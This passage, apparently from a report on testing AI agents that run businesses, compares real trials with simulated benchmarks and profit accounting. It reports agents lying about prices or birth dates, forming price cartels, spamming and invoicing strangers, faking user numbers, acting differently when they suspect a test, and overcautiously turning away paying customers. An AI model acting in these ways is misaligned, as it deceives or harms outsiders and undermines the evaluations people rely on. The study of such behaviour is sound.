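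Bad preparation can hurt an agent just as much. When Saul tried to pay for its testers, a fault at the bank kept it from getting the security code for its card. Bottleneck Labs admits that it had not tested this adequately. Saul turned to its other card, but the login had expired. It logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer, but nobody had given it the login details it needed. Of these problems, only the wrong email address was clearly Saul's own mistake.

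In an ordinary company, an employee with a broken card would tell the boss, who would get it replaced. Under the strict rule, an operator who finds such a fault must either leave it alone or break the rule. Operators could avoid much of this problem by rehearsing before the start, with a person using the agent's own accounts and tools to buy something, place an advertisement and receive a payment. If the equipment still failed during the trial, the operator could discard the run and say so.

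### Websites that keep out software

Saul's other obstacles were harder to prepare for. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, where companies announce new products, and login errors made it difficult to buy advertisements from Apple and Meta. It then asked Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed within a few hours. A bot check then blocked Saul, so it asked Roberts to write the post himself, and he agreed.

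A check for bots, like the law on signatures, has little to do with business ability. The forum's check might have kept out even the best marketing agent, though a ten-year-old could probably have passed it. It mostly makes it harder to tell whether Saul could sell an app.

For a reader worried about agents acting without their operators, the test should measure whether an agent can get past the check. An agent trying to earn money for its own purposes would meet the same obstacles, and it is useful if they stop it. People disagree about the rule largely because they disagree about what the test is for. There is good reason to let a human click through the check when measuring business ability, but not when measuring independence.

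Roberts's offer raises a different difficulty because he was a human who helped the agent. The sensible reading is that the rule forbids help from the operator, not from people the agent persuades. Founders often ask strangers for favours, and getting them is part of the job. A rule against all human help would also forbid help from suppliers and, taken literally, from customers.

A ban on human help can also put a scrupulous agent at a disadvantage. In MMM-Bench, Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help. Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a human, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude refused to do this, calling it "a false statement about identity". If no human may step in, an honest agent can get stuck on a form that another agent completes by lying. Neon still finished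 last, so working without help did not bring it much business.

### When the operator has to stop an agent

Bottleneck Labs did step in during its second trial, when it learned that Quinn and the agent running on Grok were sending strangers spam and invoices for work nobody had ordered. It halted both agents and cancelled the invoices. The company had little choice, because it had supplied the accounts and the agents were harming people outside the experiment.

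A workable version of the strict view therefore has to forbid help, not all intervention. Stopping an agent doesn't help it, but it does affect the result, because the agent can't earn anything in the hours that remain. Once Bottleneck Labs had cancelled the invoices, nobody could pay one by mistake either, so the operator was partly responsible for those two agents earning nothing. This does little harm to the test, since a stranger's payment for unwanted work would have been poor evidence of business ability.

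### What a zero shows

None of the 23 runs in the three trials made a profit, and 18 of them sold nothing. To make a sale, an agent has to get its accounts running, place an advertisement, attract visitors, offer them something they want and take their money, and a failure at any of these steps means no sale. The results alone therefore don't show that the agents had poor business sense.

The seven agents in the second Bottleneck Labs trial had 11 visitors between them. If each visitor had a 4% chance of buying, about the rate at which clicks lead to purchases for a typical business run by people, there would still have been a 64% chance of no sales. The result is therefore good evidence that the agents failed to reach people, but almost no evidence about whether their services were worth buying. Bottleneck Labs published the complete records of the runs, so readers can look for the step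 where each agent failed.

Astra's zero has a different explanation: it barely tried to sell. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, leads Andon Labs' published table for its simulated vending business, with an average closing balance of about $15,515. A simulation leaves out many difficulties of real trade, but a model that couldn't manage stock and prices would not do so well in one. Astra's lack of sales was probably due more to excessive caution than to incompetence.

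By the end of 2025, the best models could run Project Vend's office vending machine at a profit, according to technews. A year later, none of the 15 businesses in MMM-Bench made a profit. The ban on human help may be part of the reason, but these businesses also had only 77 hours and had to find every customer through advertising, while Project Vend had months to improve and an office full of potential customers.

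A zero shows that an agent could not or would not support itself with that equipment in that time. This is direct evidence about whether today's agents could pay their own way without further help, and for that question it matters little whether a weak sales pitch or a broken bank card was to blame. A zero is much less useful for predicting next year's results, because a bank can quickly repair a card system, and the next agent may then get much further without being any better at business.

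Profits are easier to interpret than losses when an agent has no human helpers, and the reverse is true when it has them. Without helpers, a loss may be the fault of the agent, the equipment or a website, but an honest success is hard to attribute to anything but the agent. Claude's 11 sales are therefore more informative than all the zero results. With no human to correct it, Claude thought of services, advertised them and persuaded strangers to pay, including two funeral customers who spent an average of $169 with a business less than four days old.

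## The view that only a simulated market gives comparable results

Luna's shop in San Francisco and Mona's café in Stockholm both lost money, but this doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini is the better manager. The two agents had different budgets, staff and customers, and one sold books while the other sold coffee. Supporters of a third view conclude that comparing agents requires a simulated market that is the same for every agent.

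### The case for simulation

In a simulated market, a program stands in for the suppliers, the customers and the bank, and keeps the clock. In *KiranaBench* (2026), for example, agents run a neighbourhood shop for 30 simulated days. A number called a seed fixes the opening stock and cash, the customers and the suppliers. The operator can therefore give every model the same month, then change the seed to test them all on another, which is impossible with a real shop.

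Simulation also avoids the dispute over human help. The agent needs no human signature, and the program can simulate the physical work. Every agent gets the same help, so nobody has to work out how much of the profit to credit to a helper. If the simulated bank has a fault like the one that stopped Saul from paying, the operator can repair it and restart every agent from the first day.

Real trials can also harm strangers, as Bottleneck Labs' agents did by sending spam and invoices. Simulated customers can't be harmed, so the operator can let the agent carry on and see what its methods lead to.

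The operator of a simulated market also knows things that a real shopkeeper may never find out, such as which suppliers are cheating. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which put 18 models through a simulated year five times each, measures how often agents sign deals with fraudulent suppliers and whether they do so less often later in the year.

Simulated trials are also quick and fairly cheap to repeat. Most runs of the first Vending-Bench took five to ten hours. To repeat Andon Market under the same conditions, Andon Labs would need another shop, another $100,000 and a neighbourhood that had not heard of Luna.

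### How Vending-Bench 2 works

Andon Labs built the best-known simulation. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, described the first version, and the company released Vending-Bench 2 late that year. A run of the second version goes as follows:

1. The agent receives $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a storage room elsewhere in the city. It pays a fee of $2 a day for the machine.
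2. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask about prices and place orders. Simulated suppliers reply.
3. The goods arrive at the storage room, and the agent uses software tools to move them to the machine.
4. The program works out what customers buy, which depends on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather.
5. The run ends after a simulated year, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than 10 days in a row.
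6. The score is the bank balance at the end. Unsold stock counts for nothing. Andon Labs normally averages five runs.

After running real vending machines, Andon Labs added new problems to the simulation. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after a deal. Deliveries can arrive late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also reads in its instructions that its employer "will not provide any additional help or support", much as the strict view requires.

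In the first version, a formula determined sales. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2, normal sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of 1.5. An agent that charges $2.20, or 10% more, will sell about 15% fewer cans. If each can costs the agent $1, its daily profit rises slightly, from $10 to $10.20. The program then adjusted sales for the weather and the calendar, raised them if the agent offered a good variety of products, and added random variation.

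Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The first version counted unsold stock at its wholesale price and stopped each run after 2,000 messages, so some agents got through many more simulated days than others.

### The leaderboard

When Vending-Bench 2 came out, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 second. By September 2026 neither was in the top 10, and GPT-6 Astra was first. Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it by mid-November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Before Carbon's result, Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the successive leaders' scores and found a rise of about $822 a month.

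The table gives selected scores from 新智元, Andon Labs' leaderboard and its September post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average closing balance | Multiple of the $500 start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
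| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

Even with identical rules, some of these rankings mean little. Carbon leads Astra by $970, but Andon Labs gives Astra's average a margin of plus or minus $1,074. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, with margins of more than $1,000 each. Five runs are enough to separate Astra from Fable 5.2, but too few to show which agent is first.

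The balance also doesn't show why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, makes this criticism of final scores in general. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices. This information is more useful to someone building an agent than the ranking is.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade or make agreements with each other. The Arena tests whether an agent can cope with a price war, but each agent's score depends partly on its rivals. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, 27% less than it made alone. Grok made 25% less and Opus 12% less. As a result, Opus finished slightly ahead of Grok in the Arena, though it had trailed Grok by about $1,300 in the solo version.

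Rivals can raise an agent's earnings as well as lower them. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. In an August trial, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An agent whose rivals keep a price agreement may earn more than an equally good agent whose rivals break it.

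### Comparisons with people

In the first Vending-Bench, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours through a chat window and finished with a net worth of $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, so both appear to have beaten the human.

However, the human's run covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini kept selling for 86 days on average. The human gained about $5.10 a day, compared with about $4.70 for o3-mini, even excluding o3-mini's idle days at the end. Sonnet was well ahead on either measure.

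The human also finished above the worst run of every model. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to restock before its orders had arrived, decided to close the business and then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. Backlund and Petersson suggest that people's results would vary much less than the models' did. That is plausible, but they tested only one person, once, so they couldn't measure how much people's results vary.

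For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $63,000 over the year. The current leader has reached about a quarter of that. Epoch AI describes the $63,000 estimate as what a strong human strategy could achieve, and concludes that the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance.

The people who designed the market calculated the $63,000. A human player wouldn't know the best prices or the most honest suppliers at the start, and might earn much less. The estimate shows that there is plenty of money left to make in the simulation, but not that a person would make it. To find out how much people would earn, Andon Labs would need several of them to play the same simulated year. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) does include a human baseline for its simulation, in which agents manage a lending company's finances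 for 11 years.

### Two simulated start-ups

Running a vending machine takes only a few kinds of decision. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) was designed as a harder test and simulates 500 days at a software company. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. It can't directly see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and simulated social media.

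Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them mainly by their best runs. Only three models finished with more than $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million.

Using only the best run greatly affects the result. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, around day 190, and its average across all three was about $3.8 million if those two count as zero. All three runs used the same seed, so much of the difference between them probably came from the agent's own decisions. That would be hard to establish with three real companies.

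*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent $200,000, eight employees and a year. The agent chooses jobs from a marketplace and assigns employees to them. It loses money if it misses a deadline, and each completed job raises the pay of the employees who worked on it.

About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients cheated it or risk accepting their work again.

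Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million over three runs. One run ended at $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.5 million. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, averaged $1.21 million at an inference cost of about $8 a run, compared with $86 for Opus. Seven of the 12 models finished below $200,000 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sensible rule to do one job at a time but accepted four on the next turn.

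### The designer decides what earns money

The designer of a simulated market has to specify what customers want, which nobody has to do in a real market. The agent's score then depends on how well it adapts to the designer's choices.

In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adds computing capacity when usage rises. It uses no language model, yet it finished with $15.8 million, more than any agent. However, they had tried many settings to find a good one, whereas each agent got three attempts and had to learn the market as it went. The program's success shows that fixed rules can work very well in this market, but it is weak evidence that they would work in a real software company, whose customers don't follow a formula.

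In YC-Bench, an agent that keeps working for the same client can eventually halve the effort each job takes, so the best models concentrate on one or two clients. A real founder might hesitate to rely on so few, because the company would be in trouble if its main client went bankrupt. The YC-Bench paper acknowledges that its simulation has no random shocks of this kind, and that the agent can't hire or fire anyone.

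The amount of memory is another choice. When He and colleagues let four models see 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's closing balance rose by 123%, while GPT-5.4 completed over 60% fewer jobs. Every model had the same memory in each comparison, but the setting still favoured some over others.

Chen and colleagues also criticize Vending-Bench for using a language model as the supplier, because such a supplier may reward promises that a real one wouldn't believe. In one of Andon Labs' own examples, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Real suppliers sometimes believe such lies too, but they know roughly what their competitors charge. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

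Designers can replace the language model with fixed rules, as CEO-Bench mostly does. This prevents the agent from talking its way to an impossible discount, but also makes the simulation a worse test of negotiation.

Supporters of simulation can rightly reply that every test rewards what its designer chooses, and that the comparison is still fair because every model takes the same one. But the ranking may apply only to that test. Opus 4.7 finished slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol in Vending-Bench 2, but in CEO-Bench, Sol's best run ended with $11.3 million and Opus 4.7's with about $71,000.

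### Agents that recognize the simulation

An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes the market is simulated. Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled the paper about it. 新智元 quotes the model as recalling that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, the three values in the sales formula of the first Vending-Bench.

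Fable 5.2 came 12th. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It missed wholesale discounts by placing small orders, and it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought the model's caution explained only part of the low score. Some suspicion was reasonable, since Vending-Bench 2 contains dishonest suppliers, but a real shopkeeper who treated every complaint as a trick would also do badly.

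Other evidence suggests that Fable 5.2's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the top said the task was part of a benchmark. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and it concerned cheating rather than profit.

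Anthropic's own safety audits provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed.

An agent that suspects a trap may earn less in a simulation than it would in a real shop, while one that remembers the sales formula may earn more, because it knows something about its customers that no real shopkeeper could know. YC-Bench was new, which He and colleagues thought protected it from this problem, but they also released its code, which future models may see in training. Operators can keep new simulations private, but then outsiders can't check what the designer chose to reward.

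### Simulated gains and real losses

Andon Labs doesn't treat its simulations as a substitute for real trials, and by August 2025 it had installed seven real vending machines in offices. Fable 5.2 seems to provide a direct comparison between the two settings. In Vending-Bench 2, it turned $500 into $9,628. In Make Me a Million-Bench, with real customers, its five businesses lost an average of $203. On their face, these results suggest that the simulation makes business look easy.

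The lengths of the two trials account for some of the difference. Make Me a Million-Bench lasted 77 hours. In the first Vending-Bench, suppliers replied the next day and goods took a few more days to arrive, so an agent stopped after 77 hours would probably also have had less cash than it started with. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues shortened the CEO-Bench simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting balance.

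The agents also had different jobs. A simulated vending machine has customers from the start, as long as it stocks something they want at a reasonable price. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the agents had to find every customer themselves and deal with sign-up forms and terms of service, which Vending-Bench leaves out.

Even the models' rankings are hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra far outscored Fable 5.2 in the simulation, but in the real trial Astra's successor ranked above Fable on profit and below it on sales.

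Simulated profits can't be scaled up to Suleyman's test either. Gemini 4 Carbon multiplied its money by 33 in Vending-Bench 2, more than three times the multiple Suleyman asked for. But one vending machine can sell only so much stock. Even Andon Labs' good strategy would make only $63,000 in a year, so no agent, however able, could turn $100,000 into $1 million there.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Luna, offers a slightly better comparison because it has run companies in both settings for longer than a few days. It started YC-Bench with $200,000 and finished with an average of $103,000, and its best run in CEO-Bench ended with $38,000 of the original $1 million. It has also lost money running Luna's shop, but most models lost money in both simulations, so a loss would have been a fair guess for almost any of them.

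A stronger check would use the same business in both settings. An operator could run several models in real vending machines for a few months, build a simulation from the sales records, and run the same models in it with the same instructions. If the models finished in the same order in the simulation as in the real machines, operators could rely on the simulation's ranking for that kind of business, even if all its dollar figures were wrong.

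## Starting capital, free assets and running costs

Gemini 4 Carbon multiplied its money 33-fold in Vending-Bench 2, but it started with $500, so it gained only about $16,000. Suleyman's tenfold target, from $100,000 to $1 million, requires a gain of $900,000, about 56 times as much.

### What the starting sum changes

The starting sum limits which businesses an agent can try. With $100,000, Luna could furnish and stock a shop. In MMM-Bench, Claude had $1,000 for each business and sold permit reports and funeral programmes, which need little or no stock.

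An agent with more money can also test more ideas. Claude turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, and at that rate an agent needs about 175 clicks for a 95% chance of at least one sale. If Claude's businesses spent nearly all their money on advertising, each click cost them about $2.60, so testing one idea with 175 clicks would cost about $460. An agent with $300 couldn't afford one such test. An agent with $1,000 could afford only two, so it would need to guess well what people want. An agent with $100,000 could afford more than 200 and use the results to learn what people want.

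ClawWork, a benchmark that pays agents for completed tasks, starts each agent with $10 and charges it for its running costs. The blog Reliable Data Engineering points out that an agent spending $8 on research for a $25 task makes a profit but has almost no margin for error. If the work earned nothing, the agent would have $2 left for the next task.

Even so, a tenfold return is usually easier from a small start, because a small business can grow on work alone. An agent starting with $1,000 would need to gain $9,000, or about 143 sales at Claude's average price of $63, before costs. An agent starting with $100,000 would need about 14,300 sales, and there may not be that many builders who want a permit report quickly.

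The single machine in Vending-Bench 2 has the same limit. If GPT-6 Astra had started with $5,000 and still made its $15,000, it would have finished with four times its starting balance instead of 31 times, even though it had run the machine just as well.

In trading, by contrast, an agent can often earn the same percentage on a larger sum without spending more on the model. Blockport's *LLM ‘inference tax’ erodes retail Solana bot gains* reports examples from the company Agent37 in which model calls cost about $10 a day and trading made about $2. With five times the money and the same percentage return, the agent would break even. A sound strategy can therefore lose money after model costs because the stake is too small.

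The operator also has to say whether the target is a multiple or an amount. For an agent starting with $100,000, a tenfold return and $1 million are nearly the same target, and Suleyman has used both. An agent starting with $1,000 would need a thousandfold return to reach $1 million. One starting with $10 million could make $1 million with a 10% gain, which an ordinary share fund can return in a good year. Multiples are comparable only between agents that started with the same sum. An amount is more useful for readers who want to know what an agent could afford to do next.

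### What counts as profit

A closing balance depends partly on who paid the bills. A fuller definition charges the agent for everything it used:

Profit = closing cash − opening cash − inference cost − paid human labour − market value of free assets

The last three terms cover only what the agent did not pay for from its own account, so that the operator doesn't count the same expense twice. The market value of something the agent borrows, such as a computer, is the cost of renting it for the length of the trial. The market value of a gift the agent keeps is its full value on the day it arrives.

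Calculating profit from cash prevents an agent from raising its profit by paying itself, as one of Bottleneck Labs' agents did with $5. But it leaves out the value of anything the agent has bought but not yet used.

Faisal points out that Andon Labs leaves inference costs out of its MMM-Bench results. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what an agent can do, since high costs may be temporary. According to Metatrends, inference costs fell a hundredfold in two years.

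Deducting inference costs from simulated profit makes no sense, because the costs are in real money. BestHub's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation*, a summary of YC-Bench, instead lists revenue per dollar of inference, which allows a comparison without subtracting one from the other.

There is also a case for not counting the value of free assets. Bottleneck Labs asked what an agent could do "given all the tools of a real business", so its question assumes the agent has them. If every model receives the same tools, leaving out their value doesn't affect the ranking. Supporters of human help could also argue against counting the operator's time, since any founder needs a few signatures, but this is harder to accept when people work in the business every day.

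An agent that is supposed to support itself has to cover all its costs at current prices, so none of these arguments helps it.

### What Bottleneck Labs' agents lost

Saul, the single agent in Bottleneck Labs' first trial, started with $350 in cash and finished with $250.50, a loss of $99.50. The headline of the company's report gives the loss as $447, which is more than Saul started with. The summary figures below the headline do not explain the other $347.50.

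Inference is the most likely explanation. Saul's model took in 320.7 million tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text. At the $5.50 per million input tokens listed in Maxim AI's *openai.gpt-5.6-sol Cost Calculator*, that would cost about $1,764, five times the amount to be explained. But an agent sends much of the same history to the model at every step, and AI companies usually charge far less for text the model has just processed.

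The missing $347.50 works out at $1.08 per million tokens. If repeated text costs a tenth of the full price, about 90% of Saul's input must have been repeats, or slightly more once output is included. That share is plausible for an agent that made 1,129 tool calls in a day. A Mac mini explains the gap less well, because a new one costs roughly $600 and a day's rent would be far less than $347.50.

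The second trial is easier to check. The seven agents' cash fell by $359.80, from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and inference cost about $2,800. These add up to about $3,160, which matches the "nearly $3,200" that Bottleneck Labs reports, so the reported total leaves out the computers and the time of the staff who cancelled the invoices.

The table gives each loss in dollars and as a share of starting capital. It counts Saul's missing $347.50 as inference spending and uses an assumed Mac mini price of $600 and lifespan of three years.

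| What the loss includes | Saul | Seven agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash only | $99.50 (28%) | $359.80 (17%) |
| Cash and inference | $447 (128%) | $3,160 (150%) |
| Cash, inference and rent for the computers | $448 (128%) | $3,171 (151%) |
| Cash, inference and the full price of the computers | $1,047 (299%) | $7,360 (350%) |

Saul did worse than the seven agents when only cash is counted, but better when inference costs are included. The computers make little difference if the operator charges rent for them, which is fairer because Bottleneck Labs still had them afterwards.

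The table leaves out GutCheck, the app that Saul received. A simple app with 61 users might not sell for much, but building one and getting it into the App Store would still have taken Saul some of its 24 hours.

Even the $99.50 is less certain than it looks. Saul spent three hours persuading the user-testing service to accept a bank transfer, and the trial ended before the service had sent the app to any testers, according to 褚, so the five new users didn't come from that campaign. An accountant would normally record the payment as an asset, because Saul had not yet received what it paid for. That asset was probably not worth much, since the testers would have been paid to inflate the figures.

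If the seven agents had paid for their own inference, they would have gone bankrupt. On average, each used about $400 of inference and spent $51 on other things, so its $300 would have lasted about two of the three days. They might also have behaved differently, because an agent that pays for every step has a reason to take fewer steps.

At the same hourly rate, inference for MMM-Bench would have cost about $430 per business. That would raise the total loss from $2,742 to about $9,200, or from 18% of the starting capital to 61%. The true figure could be very different, because the two trials used different models and scaffolds. But Astra beat Claude by only $114 per business, so if Astra's inference cost at least $115 more per business than Claude's, Claude would have come first if inference were counted.

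### Truth Terminal and the value of gifts

Strangers can also give an agent money or attention. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, an AI account on X that the researcher Andy Ayrey created. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. That October it endorsed Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke). Its wallet later held more than $1 million in crypto. According to metatrends, Truth Terminal "proved it's possible" to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

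Turning $50,000 into $1 million is a twentyfold increase, twice the multiple Suleyman asked for, but the claim that an AI did this autonomously is much weaker.

Someone other than Ayrey or the AI seems to have made the coin. BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that on 10 October 2024 an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of Truth Terminal's posts with a link to the coin. Ayrey told the BBC that neither he nor the AI had created it. Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes the coin as a response to Truth Terminal's posts, and Daily Dot calls its makers "supposedly unaffiliated" with Ayrey. Because the account was anonymous, the evidence for his denial is largely his own word.

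Cryptonewz's *Goatseus Maximus* reports that Ayrey approved the posts before they went live, although he maintains that the AI's decisions were entirely its own. Arkham (2024), a company that tracks crypto transactions, instead described the account as free to post autonomously, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin* called the endorsement of GOAT "apparently independent". Ayrey's own description is better evidence, since he ran the account and had little reason to exaggerate his part in it.

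He also had a financial interest, even if he never sold any coins, because he approved posts promoting a coin he owned. According to IQ.wiki's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, he disclosed on 21 October that he held 1.25 million GOAT and said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity.

Ayrey also held the money on the AI's behalf, according to the newsletter Brainworms USA. Daily Dot could not tell whether the AI used the wallet, and noted that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of Andreessen's Bitcoin through a series of others. Ayrey says that Andreessen checked whether Truth Terminal was truly autonomous before sending the money. Andreessen did not respond to the BBC's request for comment.

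The permissive view might allow a human to approve posts and hold a wallet, but the source of the $1 million is a larger problem. Brainworms USA attributes the money to crypto donations, and Cryptonewz reports that groups behind other memecoins sent the account large sums of their own coins in the hope of promotion. The account did not make the $1 million by investing $50,000. Under the definition of profit above, a donation counts as a free asset and is subtracted from the closing balance, so only a later rise in its value adds to profit.

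Cryptonewz found that Truth Terminal's account had promoted only GOAT, so the other groups seem to have received nothing for their coins. The coins would have been business income, as payment for advertising, if Truth Terminal had agreed to promote a coin for a fee and then done so.

The wallet also probably could not have produced $1 million in cash. The price of GOAT depended heavily on the enthusiasm of Truth Terminal, its most famous supporter, so a large sale by Truth Terminal would probably have pushed the price down.

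Truth Terminal therefore hasn't passed Suleyman's test. It did show that a language model's writing can attract a lot of money from strangers when a human chooses what to publish. That matters to anyone worried about how an AI might acquire resources, even if none of the money counts as profit.

### Customers who come to see an AI

An AI-run shop also benefits from fame. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna acknowledged that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and wrote that novelty "won't sustain a three-year lease". If a tourist buys a candle as a souvenir of the AI shop, the shop earns revenue that it would not have earned under an equally good human manager.

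The Stockholm café gives a rough idea of how much customers' curiosity can matter. Its trade had fallen by more than 80% by November, assuming every customer in the first weeks bought something. Fading curiosity may not explain the whole fall, because other new cafés also lose customers after their opening weeks, and Mona's unreliable supply of sandwiches probably hurt trade too.

Luna wrote that novelty brings people in once, so an operator could measure this effect better by counting returning customers separately. Hiding the AI would give a clearer result, but staff would have to deceive customers about who was in charge. Curiosity about the AI can also cost money. Reporters talked Claudius into giving away its stock, and they probably would not have tried that with an ordinary vending machine.

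MMM-Bench's customers came through Google Ads, and someone who clicks on an advertisement for funeral programmes is unlikely to be buying out of curiosity about the AI. Claude's $698 is therefore better evidence of demand than a much larger sum from Andon Market would be.

Publicity may also benefit the operator, Andon Labs. If people read about Luna and then pay to use the company's platform, the shop could be a good investment for the company even while losing money every month. That income belongs in the company's accounts rather than the shop's, because the company would receive it even if Luna managed the shop badly, and might receive it sooner in that case.

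### Whether unspent money should count

Bottleneck Labs told Saul that any money left at the end would be meaningless in the evaluation, and that results after the deadline would not count. These rules change which decisions make sense. Suppose an agent can spend $1,000 on a campaign with a 10% chance of bringing in $2,000. The campaign brings in $200 on average, which is less than it costs, so an agent judged on profit should refuse it. But if unspent money doesn't count, the agent should accept, because keeping the $1,000 would add nothing to its result.

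Some readers whom 褚 quotes compared this to an office rushing to spend its budget so that head office won't cut it next year. They thought the instructions had made it rational to buy users and slash prices. Others replied that Saul could have said the job was impossible and refused. The rule helps explain the waste, but it doesn't excuse trying to fake the results. Saul still had $250.50 at the end, though this may be mainly because it had trouble with payments.

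MMM-Bench counted unspent money in full, so an agent that did nothing would have finished with all $1,000 and beaten all 15 businesses. Astra's business Exhibit Volume came closest to this, selling nothing and losing $18, according to Andon Labs. Faisal reports that Astra also interpreted the rule on 24-hour delivery so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

Unspent money should count toward an agent's score, because it still belongs to the operator and because knowing when to stop spending is a useful skill in a manager. Publishing sales next to profit, as Andon Labs does, or setting a target well above the starting sum would discourage idleness better than excluding unspent money. In Suleyman's test, an agent that left its starting $100,000 in the bank would have only a tenth of the $1 million it needed.

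A high target can encourage an agent to gamble. An agent with $60,000 and a week left to reach $1 million can't get there by selling lamps. If the operator treats every failure alike, the agent may as well gamble the $60,000. The operator can discourage this by announcing in advance that the size of a loss will also count.

### Losses larger than the stake

An operator can lose more than the starting capital. Quinn had $300 and sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them, but if people had paid and then asked for their money back after Quinn had spent it, the company would probably have had to repay them. If Luna uses up its $100,000 before the lease ends, Andon Labs will still owe the rent.

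Closing cash can overstate profit if the operator counts it too soon. MMM-Bench required the agents to offer easy refunds, so a customer might have claimed one after the 77-hour test ended. An operator could wait until the refund period ends and the last bills arrive before announcing a profit, or set aside money for late refunds and bills.

Financial accounts leave out some losses, such as the time other people spend on unwanted email. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails, and one job seeker complained of hearing about three times a day from ApplyBoost, a CV-writing service that the agent running on Grok had set up. Each email took its recipient only a few seconds, so nobody will ask Bottleneck Labs for compensation. An operator can at least report the number of emails and complaints next to the profit.

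The agent bears none of these losses. A human founder may have limited liability but usually still risks savings and reputation. Some readers quoted by 褚 argued that a company can't give an agent real powers and then blame the model for the damage. They also criticized Bottleneck Labs for setting no limits on Saul's emails or spending. Software could enforce such limits from the start, so even the strict view would allow them.

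## Time limits, repeated runs and luck

To turn $100,000 into $1 million at a steady rate, an agent has to increase its money by about 115% a month if it has three months, 47% if it has six and 21% if it has twelve. Suleyman's "few months" could therefore describe tests of very different difficulty.

### What a deadline selects for

Suppose the lamp seller in the invented case makes 20 cents of profit on every dollar it spends on lamps and advertising, and reinvests all the money. It has to sell out and restock about once a month to grow tenfold in a year, or about once a week to do so in three months. If the factory takes 30 days to make and deliver an order, the agent can't meet the shorter deadline unless it brings in more than twice what it spends on lamps and advertising.

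Short deadlines favour businesses that have low setup costs, hold little stock and collect payment in advance. A shop that cost $30,000 to fit out and then earned $2,000 a month would have lost $6,000 after one year but made $42,000 after three, with the same manager making the same decisions.

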